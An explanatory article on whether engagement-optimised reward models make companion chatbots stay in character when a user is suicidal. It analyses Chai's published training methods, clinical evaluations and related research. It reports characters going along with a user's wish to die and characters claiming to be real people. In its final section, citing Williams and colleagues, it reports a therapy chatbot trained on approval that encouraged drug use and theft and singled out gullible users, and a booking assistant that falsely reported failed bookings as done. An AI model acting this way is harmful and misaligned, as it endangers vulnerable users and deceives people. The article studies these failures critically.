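# Why companion chatbots stay in character: engagement and immersion incentives when a user is in crisis

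## Companion characters and what it means to break character

A companion product is an app or website mainly for ongoing conversation with a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Character.AI, Replika and Chai are among the best known. People use them for entertainment, role-play and company, and some users write that they want to die while in the middle of a story or a romance. Parents and state attorneys general in the United States have sued Character.AI over its chatbots' replies.

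One explanation for the worst of those replies is commercial. Companies want people to keep talking and come back, and users dislike being pulled out of a story, so a chatbot trained under both pressures may stay in character when it should break it. Testing that explanation requires knowing how these products work and what a good reply to a suicidal person contains.

### How a character works

A general-purpose assistant answers everyone in roughly the same voice. Companion products instead offer characters, some supplied by the company and some written by users, whose personalities tend to be "highly affirming and sycophantic", according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). On Character.AI, a user can pick a character that someone else has published or write a new one by supplying a name, a description and sample dialogue, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*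 (2026), a consumer-protection suit against the company. This material is called the character definition. Chai similarly asks users for a name, an opening message, personality traits and a backstory. An invented definition might begin "Corin, navigator of a merchant ship in 1720, dry humour, loyal to his captain, who is the user", followed by a few lines in Corin's voice.

A language model does the rest. It is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. When the user sends a message, the app joins the definition, as much of the earlier conversation as fits, and the new message into one long text. The model then continues that text with what Corin would plausibly say. If d is the definition, h the chat history, m the new message and r₁ to rₙ the pieces of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is

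P(r | d, h, m) = P(r₁ | d, h, m) × P(r₂ | d, h, m, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | d, h, m, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

and the system picks the pieces one at a time from these probabilities. Nothing in this arrangement corresponds to an actor behind the part who might decide to stop. A sentence such as "I am a computer program" is one more possible continuation, and after three hundred messages of seafaring talk it is probably an unlikely one, unless training or an instruction has raised its chances. Training is also where a company's commercial aims can enter, for instance through a reward model, a second model that scores replies.

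### How many people use them, and for what

Published counts of Character.AI's users differ. *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports more than 20 million monthly active users when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* (Mint) gives roughly 12 million active users, and *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (Infobae, 2026) repeated about 12 million a month in December. The larger figure is probably older, because the Kentucky Attorney General had already used it in January, relying on a statistics website's page from September 2025. Infobae also reports, from a filing by a coalition of US states, more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age below 18.

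Figures for time spent are more doubtful. Infobae gives an average of 120 minutes a day. The Kentucky Attorney General, citing press coverage from August 2025, gives a total of more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month. If 12 million people each chatted for two hours a day, the total would be about 43 billion minutes a month. The average may cover only people who open the app on a given day, but 2 billion minutes a month would then mean only about 550,000 such people a day. At least one of the numbers is wrong or measures something else.

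Luka released Replika in 2017 and reports its cumulative users rather than its monthly users. Eugenia Kuyda, then chief executive, put the total above 30 million in August 2024, and it passed 40 million in 2025. By June 2026, Chai had claimed more than 1.4 million daily users. The three services can't be ranked from these figures because one company counts sign-ups, another counts monthly users and another counts daily users.

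Research on actual conversations is smaller in scale but gives firmer evidence. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Of these, 237 donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages across 4,664 sessions, or about 100 messages a session. Only 11.8% of those surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the donated sessions, romantic role-play in 68.0%, and what the researchers call "risky and dark roleplay" in 30.7%. The researchers used language models for most of the sorting, and people willing to donate their chats may differ from other users. Still, the overlap between support and role-play matters in a crisis, because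 a message about dying on these products may be a plea for help, part of a story, or a plea expressed through the story.

### The layers that can interrupt a role

Breaking character means any reply or notice that steps outside the role. Four layers of a companion system can bring it about:

- the model's own reply, which training may have pushed towards or away from leaving the role;
- the character definition, whose writer can instruct the model never to admit to being an AI, or to drop the act if someone is in danger;
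- a classifier, a separate program that scores messages for unsafe content and deletes, blocks or replaces them;
- a notice that the app displays around the chat, such as a banner or a pop-up.

These layers can work against each other. Character.AI displays disclaimers that its characters are not real, but the Kentucky Attorney General alleges, drawing on a risk assessment by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, that characters have contradicted them by claiming to be genuine people. The same complaint describes a *60 Minutes* broadcast of December 2025 in which researchers clicked past a suicide-help message and went on chatting. In a case like that the app has broken the fiction and the character has not. (Kentucky's allegations are untested in court.)

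The distinction also matters for the commercial explanation. Training on user approval directly shapes the model's replies, but commercial pressure can affect a classifier or pop-up only through a manager's decision about whether to have one and how sensitive to make it.

### Four kinds of break

| Kind of break | Where it usually originates | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| "I am an AI" disclaimer | Model reply or app notice | "I'm an AI, so I have never really been to sea." |
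| Refusal | Model reply | "I can't continue with this scene." |
| Deleted reply | Classifier | Corin's half-written answer vanishes and a grey line reads "Message removed." |
| Crisis referral | Model reply, classifier or app notice | "If you are thinking about suicide, call or text 988 to reach a counsellor." |

Users often call all the machinery behind such interruptions "the filter", but the four kinds of interruption have little in common. A disclaimer corrects a false belief the user may have about who is talking. A refusal ends discussion of a subject. A deletion removes words, frequently without a reason, and leaves the user to guess what was wrong with them. Only the referral contains something a suicidal person could act on. One message can combine several of these, and a refusal that ends with a telephone number is easy to build.

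Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI about their safeguards between July and September 2025, according to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. eSafety reported that most of the four did not direct users to support services when a chat turned to suicide or self-harm. The announcement carried by Medianet (2026) names Chai, Chub AI and Nomi as the services lacking self-harm support. These findings rest on the companies' own answers and describe the products as they stood in the third quarter of 2025.

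### What a good response to a crisis contains

A crisis signal is a message that states or implies suicidal thoughts, self-harm or immediate danger. According to suicide-prevention guidance, anyone who receives one should notice it, ask about it directly, stay engaged, and connect the sender with human help.

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, used a more detailed version, a codebook that clinicians had created to judge chatbot replies. Its five elements are that a reply should name the specific danger, show concern, encourage the person to reach out to others, give a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invite further talk about the problem instead of changing the subject. Vague language or a listed helpline is not enough to name the danger. The codebook does not require the chatbot to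 ask directly about suicide, but the research that Judd and colleagues review supports doing so, since asking in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

Some of these elements are easier to judge than others. Judd and colleagues re-analysed earlier ratings made with the codebook, measuring agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.82 on whether a reply gave a specific resource and 0.64 on whether it recognised the risk. It is easy to check whether a reply includes a telephone number, which may be partly why regulators and companies concentrate on referrals, though a referral is only one of the five elements.

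The team's own experiment shows how a cautious reply can still be inadequate. Posing as five fictional clients, 43 therapists and trainees wrote to OLMo-2-32b, an openly published general-purpose model. In each of seven turns, the client disclosed a new risk factor for suicide, such as a past attempt, hopelessness or a diagnosis of depression. The participants rated all 829 replies. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite further conversation, and it often did not explicitly acknowledge the risk. The researchers worry that a person at risk could take this withdrawal as dismissal or abandonment. They tested only one model, with five of the 5,040 possible orderings of the risk factors, and clinicians played the clients, so the exact rates may not apply to other systems. But by the clinicians' standard, breaking character in a way that also ends the conversation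 is a poor response.

### Protective replies inside the role

A character can follow much of the guidance without leaving its role. Suppose Corin's captain writes that she does not want to wake up tomorrow, and Corin, still speaking as the ship's navigator, puts down his charts and asks, "Are you thinking of killing yourself? I'm listening, and I want to know who is near you tonight." He asks directly about suicide, shows concern, keeps the conversation open and turns her attention towards people who could help.

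A crisis line number is harder to fit into the story. A sailor in 1720 wouldn't know one, and a user may assume that a number given in the story is fictional. The user may also doubt that the concern is real, since a worried navigator would suit the plot. A designer can let Corin give the number even though it breaks the fiction, or have the app display it beside the chat while Corin keeps talking. Only evidence from users can show how a person in real danger would respond to either approach.

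Staying in character and encouraging harm are therefore separate matters. A character can stay in role and go along with a user's wish to die, the kind of failure at issue in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with Character.AI chatbots. A model can also leave the role and do nothing useful, as when it responds with a curt refusal to a user's first admission that they are suicidal. Researchers have to record both whether each reply stayed in role and whether it met the user's needs. Counting breaks alone would mark Corin's question as a failure and the curt refusal as a success.

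### The incentive claim in three links

The commercial explanation amounts to a chain. Each link could hold while the others fail, and the explanation needs all of them.

The claim that companion products reward immersion, the user's experience of the conversation as an unbroken fiction or relationship, depends on two conditions. Replies that preserve immersion must score better on measures the company cares about, such as user ratings, mean conversation length (the average number of user messages per session) and retention (the share of users still active a given number of days after their first conversation). The company must also train or select its models on those measures. Zhang and colleagues found that people hold long and intimate conversations with characters, which is consistent with the claim but does not establish it. The length might come from the subject, the hour or the user's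 loneliness, regardless of how the model behaves.

Users punish companion chatbots for breaking character, which they can do by giving a low rating, requesting a different reply to the same message, complaining or leaving. Complaints are easy to find, but it is hard to judge from them how common the objection is, because people who did not mind an interruption rarely write about it. Anger at a deleted love scene is also little evidence of how users react to a crisis referral. If they resent the deletion but tolerate the referral, engagement incentives are a much weaker explanation for why chatbots stay in character during a crisis.

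The explanation assumes that the resulting habit carries over to a crisis, which is its most demanding step. A preference learned from ordinary role-play would have to govern the reply to a crisis message, with no other layer of the product stepping in. Bad replies in a crisis also have rival explanations. The model may have missed the signal or read it as fiction, or the character's author may have forbidden it to leave the role. The model that Judd and colleagues tested often failed to acknowledge the risk, though it was not a companion product. Alarming transcripts alone, however many, therefore cannot show whether incentives produced the replies. Testing that requires sending the same crisis message to the same model with and without a role to play, or before and after training on what users reward.

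## Training a companion on conversation length, retries and retention

Most companies that make companion chatbots do not publish what they train their models on. Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, did so in March 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how the company turned users' ordinary behaviour into a training signal and tested the results on people using the app. They wrote that developers of social chatbots should optimise for engagement and entertainment. Theirs is still the fullest public account of a companion trained for engagement. They did not study replies that break character, but they gave enough detail to work out how their method would treat one.

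The paper is a company preprint and reads like an unfinished draft. Several sentences have an "X" where a number should be, and the text still contains a note to add an explanation. According to the abstract, conversations grew by up to 70%, but that figure appears in none of the tables. The tables are complete, though, and most include margins of error. Chai also released the models, the anonymised conversations and the labels, so outsiders can check part of the work.

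### What Chai measures

Irvine and colleagues treat a session as a series of pairs, each made up of a user message and the reply to it. If D is a collection of sessions and |C| is the number of pairs in session C, then

Mean conversation length = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|, summed over every session C in D

The retry rate is the share of replies that users regenerated, meaning that they asked the app for a different reply to the same message. Let A be all the replies in those sessions, and let G(r) equal 1 if the user regenerated reply r at least once and 0 otherwise:

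Retry rate = (1 / |A|) × Σ G(r), summed over every reply r in A

Chai also asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. If B is the set of replies that users did rate, and H(r) equals 1 when reply r received at least S stars and 0 otherwise,

S-star rate = (1 / |B|) × Σ H(r), summed over every reply r in B

The last measure follows a group of new users over time:

Day-X retention = (users who chat on the Xth day after their first conversation) / (all users in the group)

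Irvine and colleagues say that businesses care most about retention, and Chai aims to improve it at day 30. But retention is slow and expensive to measure, because the same people have to stay with the same model for a month. Conversation length and retries are quicker to measure, so they stand in for it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another social chat system in live use, has a similar pair of primary measures, how often users engage and how much they engage when they do.

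Conversation length was hard to average. On 25 October 2022, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The number of very long conversations falls off so slowly that, if the plotted trend continued indefinitely, the average would be infinite, and a raw mean would vary widely from one sample to the next. The team therefore counted only conversations of at most 100 messages. This makes the average more stable but excludes the longest conversations, which are probably among the most immersive. A reply that extended a chat from 90 messages to 150 would remove that chat from the average.

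### Three ways to label a reply

A reward model learns from replies already labelled 1 for good or 0 for bad. In the method that OpenAI popularised in 2022 with InstructGPT, paid annotators rank replies by hand. Irvine and colleagues credit that method with making models more helpful, honest and harmless, but they wanted something cheaper and doubted that annotators could easily judge how engaging a reply was. They took their labels from what users did next, so nobody has to read a reply before it gets its label. These labels reflect only the user's enjoyment and miss harm that an annotator could have marked down.

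Their continuation rule assumes that the last few replies before a user leaves were the dull ones. If a session has T replies, and i is the position of one of them,

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ T − K

yᵢ = 0 if i > T − K

Here yᵢ is the label and K is the number of further messages a user must send for the reply to count as engaging. With K = 1, only the final reply gets a 0. With K = 2, the final two do. (The formula as printed gives one reply both labels, but the accompanying text makes clear that the last K replies should get 0.)

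The retry rule gives a reply 0 if the user regenerated it and 1 if not:

yᵢ = 1 − G(rᵢ)

The rating rule gives a reply 1 if it earned at least S stars:

yᵢ = H(rᵢ)

The continuation rule is the crudest of these, since people stop chatting for many reasons besides boredom. Chai's free users could send at most 70 messages a day, and conversations of exactly that length spike in the October 2022 data. The replies just before the cut-off would get a 0 however good they were. These errors matter little over millions of examples, because a daily limit cuts off good and bad replies alike, but they matter more when the reply itself gives the user a good reason to stop chatting.

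### The reward model and best-of-N selection

From these labels the reward model learns to estimate the probability that a reply is engaging, given the conversation so far:

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, u₁ … uᵢ, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

where u₁ to uᵢ are the user's messages and r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ the earlier replies. Chai built its reward models on GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model than the one writing the replies, and added a final layer that turns its reading of the text into a score. GPT-2 did better in early tests than RoBERTa, another small model. Trained on 125,000 examples, a GPT-2 reward model lengthened conversations by 8.82%, against 0.84% to 3.34% for three sizes of RoBERTa with broadly similar amounts of data.

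Irvine and colleagues gave the reward model only the last 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a conversation, or about 200 words of English. Going from 128 tokens to 256 had lengthened conversations by 2.65%, and going to 512 made no measurable difference. The last few exchanges were evidently enough to predict whether someone would keep chatting. But if a user had mentioned a suicide attempt twenty messages earlier, the reward model would probably score the next reply without that information.

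The replies themselves came from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Chai had fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further, on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had produced bland replies. The reward model left GPT-J unchanged and picked among its outputs. Each time a user sent a message, GPT-J generated N candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score:

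reply shown = the candidate r, among r¹ … rᴺ, with the largest R(r)

This is best-of-N selection, and Chai used N = 4. Raising N to 8 lengthened conversations by a further 6.90%, and raising it to 16 by 13.62%, but the computation required doubles each time N does. Making users wait shortened conversations, by 3.01% for an artificial delay of one second and 6.10% for two seconds.

The objective has no safety term. A designer could add one by subtracting a penalty from each score and choosing the candidate with the largest R(r) − λ × harm(r), where harm(r) comes from a separate safety model and λ sets how much harm counts against engagement. A designer could also remove dangerous candidates before ranking the rest. Irvine and colleagues describe neither method. The app may still have had safeguards in 2023, and other papers from Chai describe several, but they were not part of the quantity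 the reward model was trained to predict.

Users in the tests could switch between characters, but the same system ran all of them and scored their replies the same way. Adding "drop the act if anyone is in danger" to a character definition might have increased the share of candidate replies that broke character in a crisis, but the reward model would still have ranked those replies against ones that continued the story.

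### What the live tests found

Chai tested the method with A/B tests, randomly assigning users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and comparing their behavior. To measure conversation length, the team followed new and existing users for twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. To measure retention, they followed only new users, in groups of at least 10,000, for 30 days. They reported changes relative to the version with no reward model, because the app and its users changed too much between tests for raw figures to be comparable.

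When Chai selected replies for engagement, people chatted longer and more of them came back, a finding that random assignment makes fairly secure. Between 62,000 and 24 million training examples, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, more than twice what a tenfold larger reward model added. At 12 million examples, reward models trained on continuation labels lengthened conversations by 50.87%, and those trained on retry labels by 20.59%. Irvine and colleagues were not surprised by the difference, since the continuation label is nearly the same as the outcome they were measuring.

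The 30-day test is more informative. It compared three reward models. One was trained to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without a retry, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
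| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise still be using the chatbot on day 30, a 30.3% gain raises that to about 13. Each retention figure has a margin of roughly 4.5 points either way. Retry labels therefore clearly improved retention more than continuation labels did, but the extra gain from using both rather than retries alone could be chance.

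Retry labels barely lengthened conversations, yet they did twice as much for retention. A possible reason is that a retry picks out one particular reply as unwanted, whereas the end of a session may have nothing to do with the last reply. For the incentive claim this makes retries the signal to watch. If users regenerate disclaimers and refusals more often than other replies, a company training for retention would be teaching its reward model to score them down even if they never ended a single conversation. Irvine and colleagues did not sort the regenerated replies by type, so nobody can tell from the paper whether this happened. The dataset they released marks which replies users regenerated, and a researcher could use it to find out. (Fewer retries cannot be the whole explanation for the better retention. All three reward models cut the retry rate by about the same amount.)

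The retention gains also grew over the month, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. A twelve-hour test would miss most of that growth.

Star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, three to 10.8%, two to 3.1% and one to 1.6%. A reward model that predicted two or more stars lengthened conversations by 8.70%, and one that predicted three or more did so by 9.81%. A model that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.24%, with a margin of error of 2.47 points, so it may have had no effect. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. That would fit a system that learns to avoid whatever annoys people, though again they did not look at what the one-star replies contained.

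A final test paired the same kind of reward model with Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned by other developers. Pygmalion alone lengthened conversations by 16.40% compared with Chai's own GPT-J, and adding the reward model raised the gain to 54.33%. The reward model had lengthened conversations with Chai's GPT-J by 36.87%, so it added about the same amount in both cases. Replacing the chat model therefore need not weaken the pressure towards engagement, because the company can keep using its reward model to choose among the new model's replies.

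### A worked example: a helpline at reply eight

Irvine and colleagues did not test how their method treats a crisis referral. The following is derived from their rules, using invented conversations and round numbers.

In an example with K = 2, a user tells the character in the middle of a romance that she does not want to be alive. In reply 8 the character steps out of the role, expresses concern and gives her the number of a crisis line. She closes the app without writing back, so reply 8 gets the label 0. Reply 7 also gets a 0, because only one message followed it. In a second conversation, identical up to reply 8, the character stays in the role and continues the romance. The user keeps writing until reply 12, so reply 8 gets the label 1 because four messages follow it.

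The labels would be the same if the first user had closed the app to call the crisis line and the second had kept writing because she was still in distress.

One pair of conversations would teach a reward model almost nothing. But suppose the pattern holds across thousands of them, with users sending at least two more messages after 90% of in-role replies and after only 60% of replies that break character. An accurate reward model would score an in-role reply near 0.9 and a break near 0.6. If it always ranked them in that order, the app would show a break only when every candidate was a break. With q as the probability that any one candidate breaks character,

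P(break shown) = q^N

If half of all candidate replies break character, selection alone would cut the share of displayed replies that do so to 6.25% when the app chooses from 4 candidates, and to about 0.0015% when it chooses from 16.

| Share of candidates that break character | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 0.39% | 0.0015% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
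| 99% | 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

The lower rows matter because q depends on how the company has trained the chat model. If the model breaks character almost every time someone mentions suicide, best-of-N selection has few in-role replies to choose from and can do little harm.

The result depends most heavily on the assumption that the reward model always ranks a break lower. Suppose instead that, when it compares one break with one in-role reply, it scores the break higher with probability e. With two candidates and q = 0.5, both break character a quarter of the time and exactly one does half of the time, so

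P(break shown) = 0.25 + 0.5 × e

That is 25% if e is 0, but 40% if e is 0.3. Selection makes no difference if e is 0.5, and it makes breaks more common if e is higher.

There is some reason to expect e to be well above zero, because a person in distress may welcome a worried reply and answer it, and the continuation rule then gives that reply a 1. The rule can also reward concern expressed in character, such as Corin's question to his captain, which invites an answer. Of the elements in the clinicians' codebook, a referral is the most likely to score poorly because it may send the user to someone else, while an invitation to keep talking could score rather well.

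The example also assumes that q is the same in every crisis. Suppose a model breaks character in every candidate reply when a user states a suicidal intention outright, and in none when the user only hints at one. If the two situations are equally common, half of all candidates are breaks, and the app still shows a break in half of crises whatever N is, because selection can only change the outcome when some candidates for the same reply break character and others don't.

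Crisis messages are a small part of what people send, and the reward model may have been trained on too few of them to learn anything specific. It could still score crisis referrals low because they resemble the "I am an AI" disclaimers in ordinary role-play. Experiments would have to test whether a small model generalises in that way. The calculation also leaves out any classifier or pop-up that might intervene regardless of which reply is selected.

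### When moderation raised retention

A month after the engagement paper, the company published results that conflict with the simplest version of the incentive claim. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) compared how many new Chai users returned after 30 days when separate groups were each given one of five models with different degrees of moderation.

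All five models started from GPT-J fine-tuned on literature. The team trained one version on safer literature, then trained that version further on users' suggested edits to characters' replies, once with all the edits and once with only those that passed a safety filter. The fifth model was the one trained on all the edits, with a moderation layer that rejected unsafe replies as it ran. An automatic classifier estimated the share of each model's replies that were safe.

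| Model | Safe replies | Day-30 retention, relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.5% | (baseline) |
| Safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Safer literature and filtered edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Safer literature and all edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Safer literature and all edits, plus moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The last two rows give the clearest comparison because they use the same underlying model and differ only in the moderation layer. Adding the layer raised the gain in retention from 27.6% to 34.5%. On these figures, blocking unsafe replies did not drive users away, and they may even have preferred it. Filtering the training data seems to have lowered retention, since the model trained on all the edits kept more users than the one trained on filtered edits, but the model trained on all the edits also had more training data.

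Lu and colleagues don't report margins of error or group sizes. In the earlier 30-day test, each retention figure had a margin of about 4.5 points, so a gap of 6.9 points between two groups of similar size could easily be partly due to chance. They also infer that the best level of safety for retention lies between 62.2% and 70.2%, but five models that differ in several ways at once are weak evidence for this.

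The test is also limited as evidence about crises, because the filter looked for hate, sexual content and violence but not self-harm, and the classifier that scored the replies was a general one for toxic language. A character that gently went along with a user's wish to disappear might pass both. The paper also does not report what users saw when the layer rejected a reply. If the system substituted another candidate without notice, the story continued uninterrupted, and the result shows that users are content with less offensive characters, not that they would be content with interruptions.

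Chai published *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk et al., 2023) in June 2023, three months after a Belgian widow publicly linked her husband's suicide to a character on the app. According to the paper, Chai screened each new character before release by feeding it thousands of logged conversations and running a safety classifier over its replies. The company discarded the character if too many replies looked unsafe. It also stored all conversations so that staff could trace replies that users had flagged.

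To measure progress, the team counted words. Their safety score is the share of all words in a day's conversations that appear on a list of unsafe terms:

s = (number of listed words) / (number of words in all conversations that day)

This list covered self-harm, hate speech, sexual content and violence. Measured by the count of listed words, the app became safer after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. But that count is a poor guide to how a character handles a crisis. Corin's direct question about suicide would probably make the score worse, while a tender reply that encouraged someone to give up might contain no listed word. The framework describes no procedure for a user in crisis and reports no test with crisis messages.

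The safety work ran alongside the engagement training and did not change the reward model's purpose. Under the heading of stability and robustness, Lu and colleagues say that users' ratings and suggested replies can be used to update the reward function frequently, so that the system keeps up with users' preferences.

### From choosing replies to retraining the model

Chai has since gone well beyond best-of-4 selection. Its timeline, which runs to December 2025, lists many changes to its training, usually with their effect on engagement. These are the company's claims about its own product, and it gives no margins of error or descriptions of its tests, but it states its goals unusually plainly.

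In May 2023 Chai began to use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a model by scoring its replies and adjusting its parameters in small steps to favour replies that score well. According to the timeline, the purpose was to make chat sessions less likely to end. A month later Chai introduced a larger reward model, trained on 100 million signals to reduce retries and lengthen sessions, which applied the continuation and retry rules of the March paper on a much bigger scale.

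In the worked example, best-of-N selection leaves the chat model unchanged, so q, the share of candidates that break character, stays the same. PPO changes the chat model, and if breaks tend to score low, it reduces q before selection begins. Chai moved to best-of-8 in December 2023. On the same strong assumptions as before, the app would then show a break 0.39% of the time if q were 50%, and about 0.0003% of the time if training had already reduced q to 20%.

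In March 2024 Chai adopted Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the one users preferred more likely and the other less likely. Chai credits it with a 20% rise in engagement. In March 2025 Chai added Group Relative Policy Optimization, which generates several replies to the same message and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Chai credits this with another 15%. Both methods compare replies, so they make a reply that breaks character less likely whenever users prefer an alternative that stays in character or the reward model scores one higher.

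Chai also stopped relying on a single chat model. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that picks one of three models at random to write each reply in the same conversation. Each model still used best-of-N selection with a reward model of the 2023 design. In a 30-day test, the blend beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on retention and time spent in the app.

The mixture of three small models produced more engagement than GPT-3.5, but each of the three on its own produced less, even with a reward model. This gives little support to the idea that GPT-3.5 did worse than the mixture because OpenAI built it for general use and it broke character more often. Lu and colleagues attribute the mixture's gain to variety. In a crisis, a mixture could also behave inconsistently. One model might offer a helpline and the next, picked at random, might return to the romance,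 although its input would include the helpline message.

By late 2025 the stated goals had become more commercial. According to the timeline, Chai began research on larger models in November to increase revenue and screen time, and both rose by 25% after it deployed two such models in December.

### Chai's crisis safeguards in 2026

The company's public statements on safety have changed too. Chai (2026) said in a February press release that it was developing a classifier to scan conversations in real time for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. It also said that characters should respond with compassion and point people towards helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family, and that it was using both model training and product changes to achieve this. The 2023 papers contain nothing comparable. But the release does not report how many crisis messages the classifier catches or what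 users see when it catches one. It refers readers to the June 2023 framework, which counts unsafe words, for the method behind these measures.

The announcement is hard to check against outside evidence because eSafety's findings, which faulted the self-harm safeguards of Chai and other companies, cover an earlier period. Chai may have improved since. In July 2026, while Apple was reviewing the app for the App Store, Chai (2026) announced what it called an entirely new AI governance system and described red teaming, in which staff try to get round the app's protections. It called this version its safest yet and again published no results.

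Neither announcement mentions the reward model. If Chai still trains on whether users continue and whether they retry, a new classifier would catch some dangerous conversations but wouldn't change what the characters learn from all the others. It could even make the problem worse, because when the classifier interrupts a chat to show a helpline and the user leaves, the continuation rule gives the last replies a 0, including any in which the character had begun to respond well. Chai could avoid this by keeping such conversations out of its training data, but it has not said whether it does.

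## What models learn from user approval

Crisis messages are rare, so most of what a model learns from users' approval comes from ordinary conversation. The incentive explanation therefore depends on some of that learning carrying over to a crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, and found signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about 1 in 300. Suicidal messages are presumably rarer, but even if they appeared in only 1 in 3,000 conversations, a million conversations would contain more than 300, which may be enough for a model to learn from directly.

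Most of the relevant experiments concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or encourage their plans even when doing so is dishonest or bad for them. People often approve of replies that agree with them, so training on approval makes such replies more common. Models may also learn sycophancy from the text they are first trained on. It was still unclear how much each source contributed when Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of approval alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

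### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In the setting closest to a companion product, it played a therapy chatbot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tens of thousands of opening situations in which a user described a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger. (Suicide was not among the 12 topics.) Another copy of Llama then took the user's point of view and rated the reply from 1 to 10. A language model gives every possible rating k a probability p(k), so the researchers could use the average as the reward:

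R = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations per setting, treated the ten with the highest rewards as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only replies individually marked as good or bad, and used the retrained model to generate the next round.

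Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. In one example, it praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from her workplace to pay for gambling, and advised her on how to do it without anyone noticing. A booking assistant trained the same way learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

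The researchers instructed the simulated users to approve of harmful replies, so the result shows how quickly approval can undo safety training, but not how often real people would reward such replies.

### Singling out 2% of users

In a further test, Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The others approved of sound advice. Each conversation opened with notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

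Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still advising the rest properly. This is probably partly because of how the method selects examples. Two per cent of 160 conversations is about three. If a harmful reply delighted all three users, their conversations could make up three of the ten positive examples, or 30%. A company that trains only on its most enthusiastic ratings could over-represent a small group in the same way.

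When gameable users, who reward harmful behavior, differed from other users only in liking red instead of blue, the model learned to target them faster than when they were described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more cautious. In another version, the opening messages were identical, and the model had to infer from the conversation whether a user was gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users, so its mistakes also harmed people who would not have rewarded the harm.

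This makes average scores a poor check on a companion product. A model could give good replies to nearly every test message about suicide and still go along with the few users whose histories resembled those of people who had rewarded it for agreeing. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed, including no change at all for the model trained with 2% gameable users.

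### Adding safety data or a veto model

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

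The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a veto model to read each conversation and keep harmful ones out of the thumbs-up data. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and they tried a version that used the vetoed replies as negative examples. Vetoing often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. The therapy chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the check. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

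A veto model for a companion product could likewise fail to block a reply in which a character tenderly went along with a user's wish to die. If users rewarded such replies, training would make them more common.

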